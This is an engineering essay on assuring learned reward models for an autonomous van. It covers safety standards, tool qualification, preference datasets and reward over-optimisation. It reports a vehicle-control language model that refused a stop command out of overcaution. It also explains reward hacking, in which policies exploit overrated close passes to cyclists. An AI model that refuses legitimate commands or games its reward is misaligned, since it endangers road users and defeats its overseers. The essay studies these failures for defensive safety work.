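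Suppose the van's developers will accept one close pass in 100,000 miles, and the van overtakes 200 cyclists every 1,000 miles. The planner may then choose a close pass in one of every 20,000 overtakes. If it generates 100 candidate plans for each overtake and 50 of them pass too close, any of those 50 could wrongly rank first. To guarantee the target without assuming anything about how the errors are related, the team must keep each close plan's chance of ranking first below one in a million. If an upgraded planner generates 1,000 candidates, 500 of them too close, the limit falls to one in ten million.

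The stop-sign detector sees the same sign in many frames, so it can miss the sign in one and still find it in the next. For a reward model, however, each additional candidate plan is another chance to be wrong. Errors on similar plans tend to occur together, so the true limit is probably looser than one in a million, but the team can't know how much looser without studying the planner. The requirement should therefore apply to the plan that the van finally selects, as with the frequencies in an FMEA.

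### Reward modelling as a remedy

No clause or annex heading in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions reinforcement learning, reward functions or preference data. Supervised learning is the only learning method named in the clause headings, in the part on deriving safety requirements. The van's reward model fits there because it learned from labelled pairs.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined how existing standards apply to language models that control vehicles. They found that ISO/PAS 8800 gives only a few short sections to value alignment, which it defines as behaviour "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". It suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, robustness testing and reward modelling. Feakins and colleagues interpret reward modelling as training on feedback from people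 or from another AI.

ISO/PAS 8800 presents reward modelling as a way to make a system's behaviour match what people want, but in the van, the reward model causes the mismatch. A team could follow the standard's suggestion and record reward modelling as a measure it has taken without examining the reward model itself.

The definition also joins human values and developers' intentions, which can conflict. The viewers who preferred a quick pass expressed a human value of a sort, while the developers intended the van to keep cyclists safe. Feakins and colleagues found a related conflict when they tested four language models in a system that uses spoken commands to control a vehicle. One model refused a command to stop. They attribute this to a tendency to refuse too much, which arises in the model's general training and becomes a safety problem once the model is in a car.

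A revision is at an early stage. ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. A month later, it abandoned a proposal for a second PAS on general requirements, and in October it registered two parts of a full International Standard instead. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts for the series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for methods such as machine learning.

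Work on two technical reports began in June. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) will give examples, and DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) will cover measurement. The published scopes of the two new parts do not mention objectives or preferences. Part 1 would be a natural place to distinguish a model that acts from a model that defines what counts as acting well, since every later part will use its vocabulary.

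### The dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a dataset lifecycle that covers safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. The subclause on safety analysis is the longest, at about six pages. As Hawkins summarises the rules, developers must look for insufficiencies in the data, find their root causes, and determine whether they could violate the AI safety requirements. They must then write dataset requirements that address those insufficiencies, and link each one to the safety requirement it supports.

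The van's developers could do all of this for their comparisons. A process FMEA would already have traced the shortage of cyclist pairs to the places where the team recorded its clips. The shortage puts at risk the safety requirement to rank plans by whether they keep 1.5 metres from a cyclist. A dataset requirement linked to that safety requirement would call for more cyclist pairs.

The gap between verification and validation is wider for preferences than for most data. In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks that the dataset meets its requirements, and validation checks that it suits its purpose. Counting the comparison pairs that involve cyclists is verification. Validation has to establish that the choices people made in those pairs, under the conditions in which they made them, are a sound basis for driving near cyclists, which a count can't show.

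Maintenance carries its own risk. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the "data flywheel", in which a company finds its system's mistakes in the field, has them relabelled, retrains the model and releases it again. The paper reports that Waymo uses a critic model to find poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles, and feeds those cases into a simulator for reinforcement learning.

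If the van's developers used their reward model as the critic, it would miss its own mistakes, and each cycle of the flywheel would add data unrelated to the fault. The team should therefore also select examples by passing distance, hard braking and complaints from the public.

### Relevance, balance and completeness

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify the properties of a dataset that bear on safety. Hawkins uses four, which also appear in AMLAS. Imrie and colleagues define them as questions. Relevance asks how well the data match the conditions of use, accuracy whether the data are correct with respect to ground truth, balance whether their distribution is appropriate, and completeness how much of the operating domain they cover. Applied to three datasets for a van, they look like this:

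| Property | Labels for a pedestrian detector | Recorded driving for a policy | Comparisons for a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The camera and its position match the van's | The drivers used a similar van in similar streets | The clips show plans that the planner can produce |
| Accuracy | Each label marks a real pedestrian | The log matches what the driver did | The record matches what the viewer chose |
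| Balance | Children and wheelchair users appear often enough | Drivers overtake cyclists often enough | Enough pairs differ in the gap to a cyclist |
| Completeness | Images cover darkness, rain and partly hidden people | Drives cover these conditions and recovery from mistakes | Pairs cover these conditions, with good and bad plans in each |

Relevance is the easiest to carry over. Hawkins's images came from German roads, so for a vehicle in the UK the team removed images of signs that British roads don't have. The van's developers would remove clips of manoeuvres their planner can't perform. They would also have to add clips whenever the planner changes, whereas a detector's images stay relevant as long as the camera and the streets stay the same.

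Balance needs more care. In Hawkins's example, warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife were rare, so the team merged them into one class, which is sensible if a vehicle should respond to all of them in the same way. If the van's developers merged cyclists and parked cars into "obstacles at the roadside", the counts would look adequate, but the data would lose the distinction they most needed. Counting cyclist pairs can also mislead, because the model can't learn the value of a wider gap from pairs in which both plans leave two metres, however many there are.

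For the completeness requirement, Hawkins lists six features of the environment, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. That gives 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every viable one. The number of cases grows faster for comparisons, because each involves two plans. With five possible gaps and four speeds, a single scene has 20 kinds of plan and 190 possible pairs. The Bradley–Terry model considerably reduces the number of comparisons needed, because it puts all the plans on one scale, and 19 well-chosen comparisons are enough to link 20 plans. This reduction depends on people's preferences fitting a single scale.

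Synthetic data fills gaps less reliably in preference data than in detection data. Hawkins's team had too few images with heavy rain and generated more. Adding rain to an image of a stop sign doesn't change the correct label. The van's developers would need new judgments for clips with added rain, because a gap that was adequate on a dry road may be too small on a wet one, which could change the viewer's choice.

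AMLAS-RL, the version of AMLAS for reinforcement learning, applies the four properties to a simulator. Imrie and colleagues want the simulator to reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply inputs like those of the deployed system (relevance), and they want the training plan to revisit situations where necessary (balance). Developers design the reward function in the next stage, when they train the policy. This order suits a handwritten reward. A learned reward has its own training data, so developers would have to go through the data stage for the reward model before starting on the policy.

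### Accuracy when people disagree

A label for a pedestrian detector describes something in the world. If two annotators disagree about whether a dark shape is a person, someone can check the next frame or the laser measurements to find out which annotator is wrong. Imrie and colleagues give a medical example in which at least three experts check each image of a skin lesion and label it cancerous if in doubt. This rule errs on the safe side, and a biopsy could settle the question later.

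Reviewers can also check logs of recorded driving. If a log records that the driver left a gap of 1.4 metres, a second sensor can confirm the figure. This doesn't establish whether the driver should have left more room, but reviewers can discard drives that break a written rule.

A comparison records which of two clips a person preferred. An auditor can confirm which clip the viewer chose, but there may be no further fact that makes the choice correct. Before concluding this, the team should rule out simpler explanations for disagreement between viewers. Some choices are slips, which the team can detect by showing the same pair again later in the opposite order. Viewers also miss things, and if a better camera angle changes their choice, the original clip didn't show enough. If viewers still disagree after both checks, they probably want different things.

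The rate of agreement alone doesn't distinguish these cases. If a share p of all viewers prefers plan A, two viewers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For the van's wide and close passes, where 95% would choose the wide one, the agreement rate is about 90%. With a 60 to 40 split, it is 52%, barely above the 50% expected if everyone chose at random. Showing each viewer some pairs twice helps, because viewers with firm views will repeat their choices even when they disagree with each other, while careless viewers won't.

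Asking more people helps where the answer is already clear. If one viewer judges each pair, 5% of the labels for the two passes will go against the majority view. If three viewers vote, this falls to 0.7%. When opinion is split 60 to 40, three votes reduce the share of labels against the majority only from 40% to 35%. A majority vote also hides which pairs viewers disagreed on, the information a safety engineer would most want.

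Training on individual choices preserves only part of that information. Suppose two plans take the same time and differ only in the gap, and a fifth of the viewers cycle. If the cyclists choose the wider gap 95% of the time and the others can't see the difference and choose at random, 59% of all choices will favor the wider gap. A model that fits these choices gives it a lead of about 0.36 points. If only the cyclists had judged the pair, the lead would have been 2.9 points. Saving a few seconds can easily add more than 0.36 points to a plan's score, so how close the van passes may depend on which viewers were recruited.

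Those shares are invented, and the team would have to measure its own. Having a language model make the comparisons instead would hide the disagreement between people without resolving it, because one model with fixed settings will give largely consistent answers. The assessor would then lose the evidence that people disagreed.

### Data requirements for the van

Hawkins writes each data requirement as a sentence that somebody can check. The van's developers could do the same for their comparisons:

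| Data requirement | How an assessor could check it |
|---|---|
| At least a third of the viewers cycle in city traffic every week, and none works on the planner | Inspect recruitment records, and compare the choices of cyclists with those of other viewers |
| Each clip includes a view from above and shows the van's speed | Ask a sample of viewers to estimate the gap, and compare their estimates with the logs |
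| At least 2,000 pairs contain plans whose gaps to a cyclist differ by half a metre or more, including pairs in rain, in darkness and with child cyclists | Count the pairs using logged positions |
| At least half the cyclist pairs use plans that the current planner ranks among its top five | Match the clips to planner logs and version numbers |
| Five people judge each cyclist pair, and the safety team reviews any pair on which they split three to two | Sample the contested pairs and read the decisions |

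The third requirement addresses the original fault directly. If the team replaces the 20 cyclist pairs with 2,000 new ones, learning to rank them lowers the average training penalty by about 0.11, more than 80 times as much as before.

An assessor should still ask how the developers arrived at 2,000 pairs. The developers could answer by training the model on 500 pairs, then 1,000, then 2,000, and recording which plan scores highest in each of a fixed set of cyclist scenes. If the highest-scoring plans are still changing between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, the team needs more data. If they have settled on close passes, the number of pairs is not the problem, and the team should examine the clips and the viewers.

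Hawkins also has people outside the development team create the verification data, and adds images of especially difficult conditions. For the van, this would mean recruiting new viewers as well as recording new clips. If the original viewers judged the new clips, they could repeat a shared misjudgment of distance, and a reward model that had learned it would still pass verification.

The requirement on contested pairs is the most demanding for the developers. Suppose three viewers prefer that the van wait behind a slow cyclist for two minutes, and two prefer that it pass on a bend with 1.5 metres of clearance. The safety team must decide which behaviour is acceptable, give its reasons and sign the decision, which then serves as a written requirement for that scene.

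## The reward model as a development tool

In the running example, the first van carries its reward model on the road. Suppose its developers instead keep the model in the laboratory, use it to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and install only the policy in the van. The reward model is now a training-time objective. If it scores close passes too highly, the policy learns to pass cyclists at 70 centimetres, although inspectors will not find the reward model in the van.

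Functional safety engineers have long dealt with software that shapes a product without being part of it. The usual example is a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a processor can run. A bug in the compiler can put a fault into a braking controller even when the controller's source code is correct. The rules for such development tools are the closest fit for a training-time objective.

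No standard seems to apply these rules explicitly to reward models, so the classification below does so by analogy. The nearest published work, *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* (2022), argues that Keras, a library for building and training neural networks, would need qualification before engineers used it in functional safety. That argument does not extend to a trained model whose scores are used to train another model.

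### Tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 classifies offline support tools by what an error in the tool could do. The definitions and examples below come from EL-Sayed (2024), a presentation titled *IEC 61508* for the certification company UL Solutions. The description of the duties also draws on an assessor's checklist from CASS (2023), a scheme for assessing conformity with the standard.

| Class | Possible effect of an error | Examples | What the developers must show |
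|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the executable code or its data | Text editor, requirements tool that generates no code | A justification for choosing the tool |
| T2 | It can hide a defect but cannot directly create one | Test coverage tool, static analyser | Also, documentation of how the tool behaves, and an assessment of how far the project relies on it and how it could fail |
| T3 | It can reach the executable code or its data, directly or indirectly | Optimising compiler | Also, evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation |

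Where a T2 or T3 tool could fail dangerously, CASS suggests working around known bugs, using only some of the tool's functions, checking its output, or using a second, different tool for the same job. Whoever validates a T3 tool must also record which version they validated, what they tested and where the results differed from what they expected. They must qualify each new version, and they can't assume that a new version of a tool as complex as a compiler has no new faults.

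EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition because it requires no risk analysis of tools and does not scale the demands on T2 and T3 tools with the SIL.

### Tool confidence in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 deals with tools in Part 8, clause 11, where the classification depends on how a project uses the tool. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains the two ratings involved. Tool impact is TI1 if the developers can argue that a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection expresses their confidence that they would prevent or catch a malfunction: TD1 is high, TD2 is medium, and TD3 covers everything else. Together these give the tool confidence level (TCL):

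| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool needs no qualification at TCL1 but must be qualified at TCL2 and TCL3, according to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*. The scale is easy to misread because TCL3 is the level at which developers have the least reason to trust the result. Siemens warns against vendors' claims that a tool has "achieved" a level. The same tool can be TCL1 in a project that checks its output thoroughly and TCL3 in one that doesn't.

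The standard offers four qualification methods: confidence from earlier use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation of the tool, and development according to a safety standard. It recommends methods based on the tool's TCL and the product's ASIL, and highly recommends validation at the strictest ASILs.

### Training the policy and judging its tests

During training, each score affects how the learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, which are data that the delivered van uses to drive. The definition of T3 includes indirect contributions like this one, so the reward model is closest to T3. A wrong score can introduce an error into the policy, so the impact under ISO 26262 is TI2.

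The detection rating depends on how the team checks the policy afterwards. If it evaluates the policy only with the same reward model, the rating is TD3 and the reward model is TCL3. If it also measures the gap to cyclists from logged positions, it has a good chance of catching the close pass and could argue for TD1 for that error. But the reward model can make other errors, such as undervaluing wheelchair users in the road, and the team may have no measurement for those. TCL3 is the safer choice until the team can measure those errors too.

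If somebody else trained the policy and the developers use the reward model only to grade its test drives, a wrong grade can hide a defect but can't introduce one, so this use is closest to T2 in IEC 61508. It is still TI2 in ISO 26262, because failing to detect an error counts as impact. If engineers review only the drives with low grades, nobody will look at a close pass that got a high grade, and the result is again TD3 and TCL3. The two uses therefore fall into different classes in IEC 61508 but can have the same tool confidence level in ISO 26262.

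The T2 classification is easy to lose. If the team trains ten policies and ships the one with the best grade, the grades have helped choose the parameters in the van, and the grader is now closer to T3. The same is true if the team sends badly graded drives back for more training. NVIDIA's AlpaJudge was used to supply rewards, select training examples and evaluate reasoning. By this analogy, the first two uses belong in T3, and only the third could be T2.

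Most of the qualification methods are awkward for a reward model at TCL3. Confidence from use requires a long record with a stable version. For software in operation, EL-Sayed calculates that a claim of no more than about one failure in a million hours, at 95% confidence, takes three million hours without a failure:

1 − e^(−t/1,000,000) = 0.95, so t ≈ 3,000,000 hours

A fleet of 1,000 vans, each driving eight hours a day, would need just over a year to accumulate that many hours. If the developers retrain the reward model every month and train a new policy on it, each policy gets about 240,000 hours. A close pass would also count as a success in the record unless somebody reported it.

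Evaluating the development process is more promising, since a reviewer who examined how the team chose its clips would probably notice that only 20 of the 10,000 pairs showed a cyclist. Developing the model according to a safety standard requires a standard that fits it. Siemens considers this method indirect even for ordinary tools, because people don't always follow the process that an auditor approved. Siemens prefers the remaining method, validation, which requires the developers to know the correct output.

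### How far the comparison with a compiler holds

Developers who test a compiler know what the correct result is, because the definition of the programming language fixes what each valid program means. They can write a small program, work out what it should do and check whether the compiled version does it. CASS expects test suites that developers can run repeatedly and automatically, with cases chosen to reflect how the project uses the compiler.

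A reward model has no equivalent of the language definition. Its developers could specify that it should predict viewers' choices and validate it against them, but the van's model would pass with high accuracy and still get cyclists wrong. They could instead specify that it should reflect what people really want from the van, but that is the true value V, which nobody has written down.

Language definitions also have gaps, though. C does not specify the results of some constructs, so CASS expects developers to use a safer subset of the language. The van's team can similarly treat its written requirement on passing distance as a partial definition and validate the reward model against it. But such requirements leave out most of what the team wanted the learned reward to capture.

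A compiler's errors also tend to show up later. If a compiler bug makes a program calculate the wrong braking distance, the program fails a test whose expected answer came from an engineer. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 defines a test oracle as a source of information for deciding whether a test has passed. Here the oracle is the engineer's answer, which is independent of the compiler. When developers use the reward model both to train the policy and to grade it, the reward model is both the tool and the oracle.

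Suppose the team simulates 1,000 overtakes and the policy passes at 70 centimetres in all of them. The reward model gives each pass 1.5 but would give a wide pass only 1, so the test report ranks this policy above one that always passes wide. The true scores are −1 for the close pass and 2 for the wide one. The team can find the error only with a measure that doesn't come from the reward model, such as the distance in metres or a fresh human judgment.

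CASS describes another check for compilers, in which the team builds an earlier version of its application with both the old compiler and the new one, runs the same tests on each build and compares the results. A difference normally means something has gone wrong, since the source code hasn't changed. The van's team could likewise train one policy with the old reward model and another with the new one. But a new reward model is supposed to produce different driving, so a difference could be an improvement or a fault. The comparison is still worth making because it shows people which drives to look at.

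The analogy is weakest in treating the reward model as the tool rather than as the tool's input. In reinforcement learning, the learning algorithm turns a statement of what to achieve into a policy, much as a compiler turns source code into a program. The reward model is closer to the source code. Engineers review source code against its requirements to establish that the programmer wrote the right program, because qualifying the compiler provides no evidence of that. An assessor who accepts a tool qualification file for the reward model should therefore still ask for the evidence that a specification would need.

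The T3 classification is still useful because it requires the team to record versions, look for failure mechanisms and requalify the model after each retraining. CASS also treats any change in a compiler's optimisation settings as a significant software modification. Similarly, it would be sensible to treat a longer training run, or a weaker penalty for straying from the starting policy, as a change that needs new evidence even if the reward model stays the same.

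Certifying the software around the model doesn't solve the problem either. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, certified tools are difficult to obtain for AI because developers usually train with off-the-shelf software such as TensorFlow. The text contrasts TensorFlow with TensorRT, a certified tool that converts a trained model into a form the product can run. But if the trained policy passes too close, a certified converter would preserve that behavior.

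### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out

ISO/PAS 8800 devotes a clause to confidence in AI development frameworks and in the tools that support the AI safety lifecycle. The libraries that train the van's policy fit naturally under this clause. The reward model is different because it is itself a product of machine learning, and the specification's scope states that the document "does not provide specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods".

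The scope also leaves out the development of AI elements that are not part of the vehicle. It covers how elements inside the vehicle interact with outside ones that can affect safety, and it allows developers to use the document as a reference where nothing more specific exists. The van's team could therefore apply the dataset lifecycle to its comparisons voluntarily, and should. But the document gives no specific guidance for the network when the team uses it to train the policy, even though the same network, with the same weights and the same mistake about cyclists, is fully in scope when it runs in the van.

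One argument for this boundary is that a development tool is less dangerous. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a commentary on a draft of TR 5469, reports that the draft treated AI inside a safety function as highly critical and AI used to develop one as less critical. The argument has some force, because a team has months to find a mistake before delivery, while a mistake in a run-time objective affects behaviour at once. But the extra time helps only if the team checks the policy with something other than the reward model.

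### Whether the new documents fill the gap

The main changes in the third edition of IEC 61508 will include new requirements for offline support tools in general, in Annex H of Part 3 (IEC, 2026). IEC's draft scope for Part 3 covers software used to develop a safety-related system as well as software inside one, so it is broad enough to include a training-time objective.

EL-Sayed presented a draft of the new scheme in November 2024. It replaces the three classes with impact classes and combines them with the safety impact of the tool's use and with the chance of catching its errors. The result is a level from 1 to 4 that determines how much evidence the developers need. At the highest safety impact, the van's two uses would come out as follows:

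| How the team would catch a wrong score | Level for training the policy | Level for grading its tests |
|---|---|---|
| By checking the scores themselves | 1 | 1 |
| By checking something derived from them, such as the policy's driving | 3 | 2 |
| By neither means | 4 | 3 |

This gives developers a good incentive to have people check the scores before training begins, because the team then needs far less evidence about the tool. However, training can involve millions of scores, people can check only a sample, and the policy will tend to exploit high scores that nobody checked. An assessor should therefore be reluctant to accept level 1 because the team checked a sample before training.

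At level 4, the draft highly recommends a verified tool specification and module tests with measured coverage. The lack of a definition is again an obstacle to the specification. The module tests are easy to satisfy and nearly worthless for a neural network, because scoring a single plan can run almost every line of its code. The scheme as EL-Sayed presents it has no separate provision for tools that learned their behaviour from data.

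TS 22440 is more likely to address the problem, though its parts are still in preparation. Its planned scope is broad enough to cover both training and grading, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part says it will include specific details on machine learning. The proposal does not mention reward models or objectives, so the committee could write guidance for AI that generates code or test cases and leave readers to apply it to reward models by analogy.

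The clearest statement so far about AI in development tools is in a proposed amendment to the European standard for railway software. *Railway Applications* (CENELEC, 2026) includes a note that tools in all three classes, T1 to T3, can incorporate AI. The amendment adds no technical requirements, but it advises developers who rely on tools with changing models or data to record the versions and consider keeping local copies. For the van's team, this would mean archiving each reward model with its comparisons and training settings. Keeping these records matters even more if the team rents a language model from a supplier to grade test drives, because an unannounced update could change the grades while the van's driving stayed the same.

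## Testing a reward model and testing a policy

A reward model has to be tested before anyone relies on it, whether it runs in the van or stays in the laboratory. Developers usually start as they would with any trained model, by counting its errors on held-out data. For preference data, they check how often the model gives the higher score to the option that people preferred. As with the frequencies in the hazard analysis, a low error rate means less for a reward model than for a policy, because an optimiser favours the highest scores, including mistaken ones.

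### One bad trajectory in a thousand

Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 trajectories. The reward model scores 999 of them exactly right, with true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The remaining trajectory is dangerous and has a true value of −100, but the model scores it 1.1.

The trajectories form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. The model misranks only the 999 pairs that contain the dangerous trajectory, so its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. But the planner chooses the trajectory with the highest score, so it picks the dangerous one every time, with a regret of 1 − (−100) = 101.

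A policy that chooses the best trajectory in 999 cases out of 1,000 and the dangerous one in the other case loses 101/1,000, or about 0.1 per decision on average. At the same error rate of one in 1,000, the planner therefore loses a thousand times as much as the policy.

Low accuracy can also be misleading. A reward model that puts the best trajectory first and ranks the other 999 in exactly the reverse of their true order gets only 999 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.2%, but its regret is zero.

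A tester who checked the first model's rankings of random pairs would need about 1,500 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a wrong one, but would find the fault on the first attempt by looking at the trajectory the planner selects.

### What weakens the example

The example assumes that the dangerous trajectory is available in every decision. If it is available in only a share q of them, the average regret is 101q, and at q = 1/1,000 the planner does no worse than the policy. For the van's close pass, q is somewhere between 1/1,000 and 1, because the pass requires a cyclist ahead and a car in the opposite lane. A run-time limit that removes the trajectory before scoring also lowers q.

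The size of the error matters too. If the overrated trajectory had a true value of 0.9 instead of −100, the planner would pick it just as reliably and lose only 0.1.

The comparison also favors the policy, because it assumes that the policy's errors are random. A real policy might fail whenever the sun is low, and a van that drives west every evening would then fail far more often than once in 1,000 decisions. The favorable result also doesn't extend to a policy trained on the faulty reward model, because training teaches that policy to choose the dangerous trajectory.

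Finally, the planner examines all 1,000 trajectories. Suppose instead that it draws a few at random and takes the one with the highest score:

| Trajectories drawn | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.10 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −9.11 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | −100 |

The true value rises at first, because two draws usually offer something better than one, but then it collapses. The learned score only goes up, so a team that tracked only that score would think it was making steady progress.

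### From test error to regret

A low test error does guarantee low regret under one condition. Write R(x) for the learned score of a trajectory x and V(x) for its true value, and let ε be the average size of the error, |R(x) − V(x)|, over N equally likely test trajectories. The planner picks x̂ instead of the best trajectory x* only if R(x̂) is at least as high as R(x*). The regret therefore can't exceed the error on x* plus the error on x̂, and those two errors can't add up to more than all N errors together:

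regret ≤ |R(x*) − V(x*)| + |R(x̂) − V(x̂)| ≤ Nε

In the example, ε is 101.1/1,000, or about 0.1, so the bound is 101.1. The actual regret is 101. To guarantee a regret below 1, the team would need an average error below 0.001.

The condition is that the test covers everything the planner can choose. If the dangerous trajectory makes up one test case in a million instead of one in 1,000, it adds only 0.0001 to the average error, and the regret is still 101. No fixed pass mark is strict enough if the optimiser can reach trajectories that the test almost never includes. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects to test sets for this reason. They can show only that a reward is accurate on the distribution of the test data, and optimising the reward necessarily changes that distribution.

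A related question is whether an imperfect reward can ever be safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses a true preference, but one that counts only the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which is truly worth 2 instead of 1.

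Such harmless simplifications are rare. If the system can use any policy, including policies that choose at random, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. But if the system chooses from a finite list of policies, other unhackable rewards always exist.

A reward that never reverses a true preference between single plans can still reverse one between policies if a policy chooses plans at random. Suppose the van's reward is 1 for every plan that stays 1.5 metres from a cyclist and 0 for every other plan, and suppose every plan in the first group is better than every plan in the second. One policy always takes a clumsy wide pass, with a true value of 0. Another takes an excellent wide pass (worth 2) nine times out of ten and a close pass (worth −1) otherwise. The second policy has the higher true value,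 1.7 against 0, but the lower reward, 0.9 against 1.

This reward is hackable under the definition, although few safety engineers would mind if the van took the clumsy pass. Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward will not necessarily lead to hacking. They still conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating that policy before deployment. This advice suits a training-time objective, but with a run-time objective the optimisation continues on the road after validation.

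### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train a policy on a reward model often penalise it for moving away from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies assign to the same choices. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy chooses each trajectory with probability

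π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/λ)

where π₀ is the reference policy. Suppose λ is 1 and the reference policy picks the dangerous trajectory once in a million decisions. Since no score in the example is below 0, a score of 1.1 can raise that probability by a factor of at most e^1.1, or about three. Three times in a million is a great improvement on every time.

But suppose the model had given the dangerous trajectory a score of 20. The factor e^20 is about 485 million, so the policy would choose that trajectory more than 99% of the time. Pairwise accuracy is the same in both cases, since 1.1 and 20 are both higher than every other score. A team that relies on a penalty of this kind therefore needs to know how large the errors can be as well as how many there are.

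Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are not very rare, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying very close to the reference policy and being no more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty for departing from the reference policy leads to steadily better outcomes. They tested two small open language reward models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The result is mildly reassuring, but they expect that real errors are not independent of the true value.

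Regularisation can help improve the true reward as well as limit the damage. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts with a reward that correlates with the true one under the reference policy's behaviour. In its traffic simulation, where a few automated cars drive among human drivers, average speed is such a reward, because higher speeds normally go with shorter commutes. Optimising speed alone broke the correlation and produced worse commutes than the reference policy. The paper proves that subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward guarantees a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation requires a smaller penalty.

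Their penalty compares how often two policies reach each state and take each action there, rather than only their action probabilities. This matters for driving because a slight change in steering can put a vehicle somewhere the reference policy never went. In four test settings, including traffic control and blood glucose, this penalty produced better results on the true objective than the usual one. The developers still need a reference policy whose behaviour they trust. A planner that just picks the option with the highest score, like the van's, has neither a reference policy nor a penalty.

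### Over-optimisation in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed a true value that they could compute easily, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 text comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised against the smaller models and recorded the gold score.

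One way to optimise was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. This is close to what the van's planner does. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different shape that also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. A KL penalty acted like stopping the training early: it did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

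The effect also occurs outside language tasks. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised imperfect rewards in many small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, and found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't predict how often real projects will have the problem. Their explanation is more widely useful. At first, many changes to a policy improve both the imperfect reward and the true one. Eventually the policy reaches the limits of what the environment allows, and the only changes that still raise the imperfect reward may lower the true one. They also derive a rule for stopping optimisation before the true reward falls.

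More data postpones the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. By this formula, increasing the comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. The measured peaks fitted the predicted curve closely, while a straight line in M fitted poorly.

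In best-of-n sampling, K is approximately log n − 1, so K stays in step with log M if the number of candidates and the number of comparisons grow roughly in proportion. If the van's developers increase the planner's candidates from 100 to 1,000, they should expect to need about ten times as many relevant comparisons. This is only a rule of thumb, because the theory assumes that true values follow a bell curve and the experiments used text. A bell curve gives almost no probability to a trajectory worth −100 when the others are worth between 0 and 1, so the formula describes average quality better than rare disasters. Aouad and colleagues mention a related model by Marklund and colleagues in which optimising over a large set of outcomes leads to catastrophe with high probability.

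### Whether benchmark scores predict policy quality

Most public benchmarks for language reward models measure pairwise accuracy. A high score would be useful evidence in a safety case if it meant that the model would train a good policy.

A reward model seems to need a high benchmark score to train a good policy, but a high score is not enough. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces one of these benchmarks, reports that its scores are a good guide for best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it describes accuracy as a prerequisite, but results also depend on the training set-up. It recommends that developers reuse the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model instead of the model itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly found that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce a better policy, and that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. A reward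 model with 7 billion parameters tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept their length much more stable.

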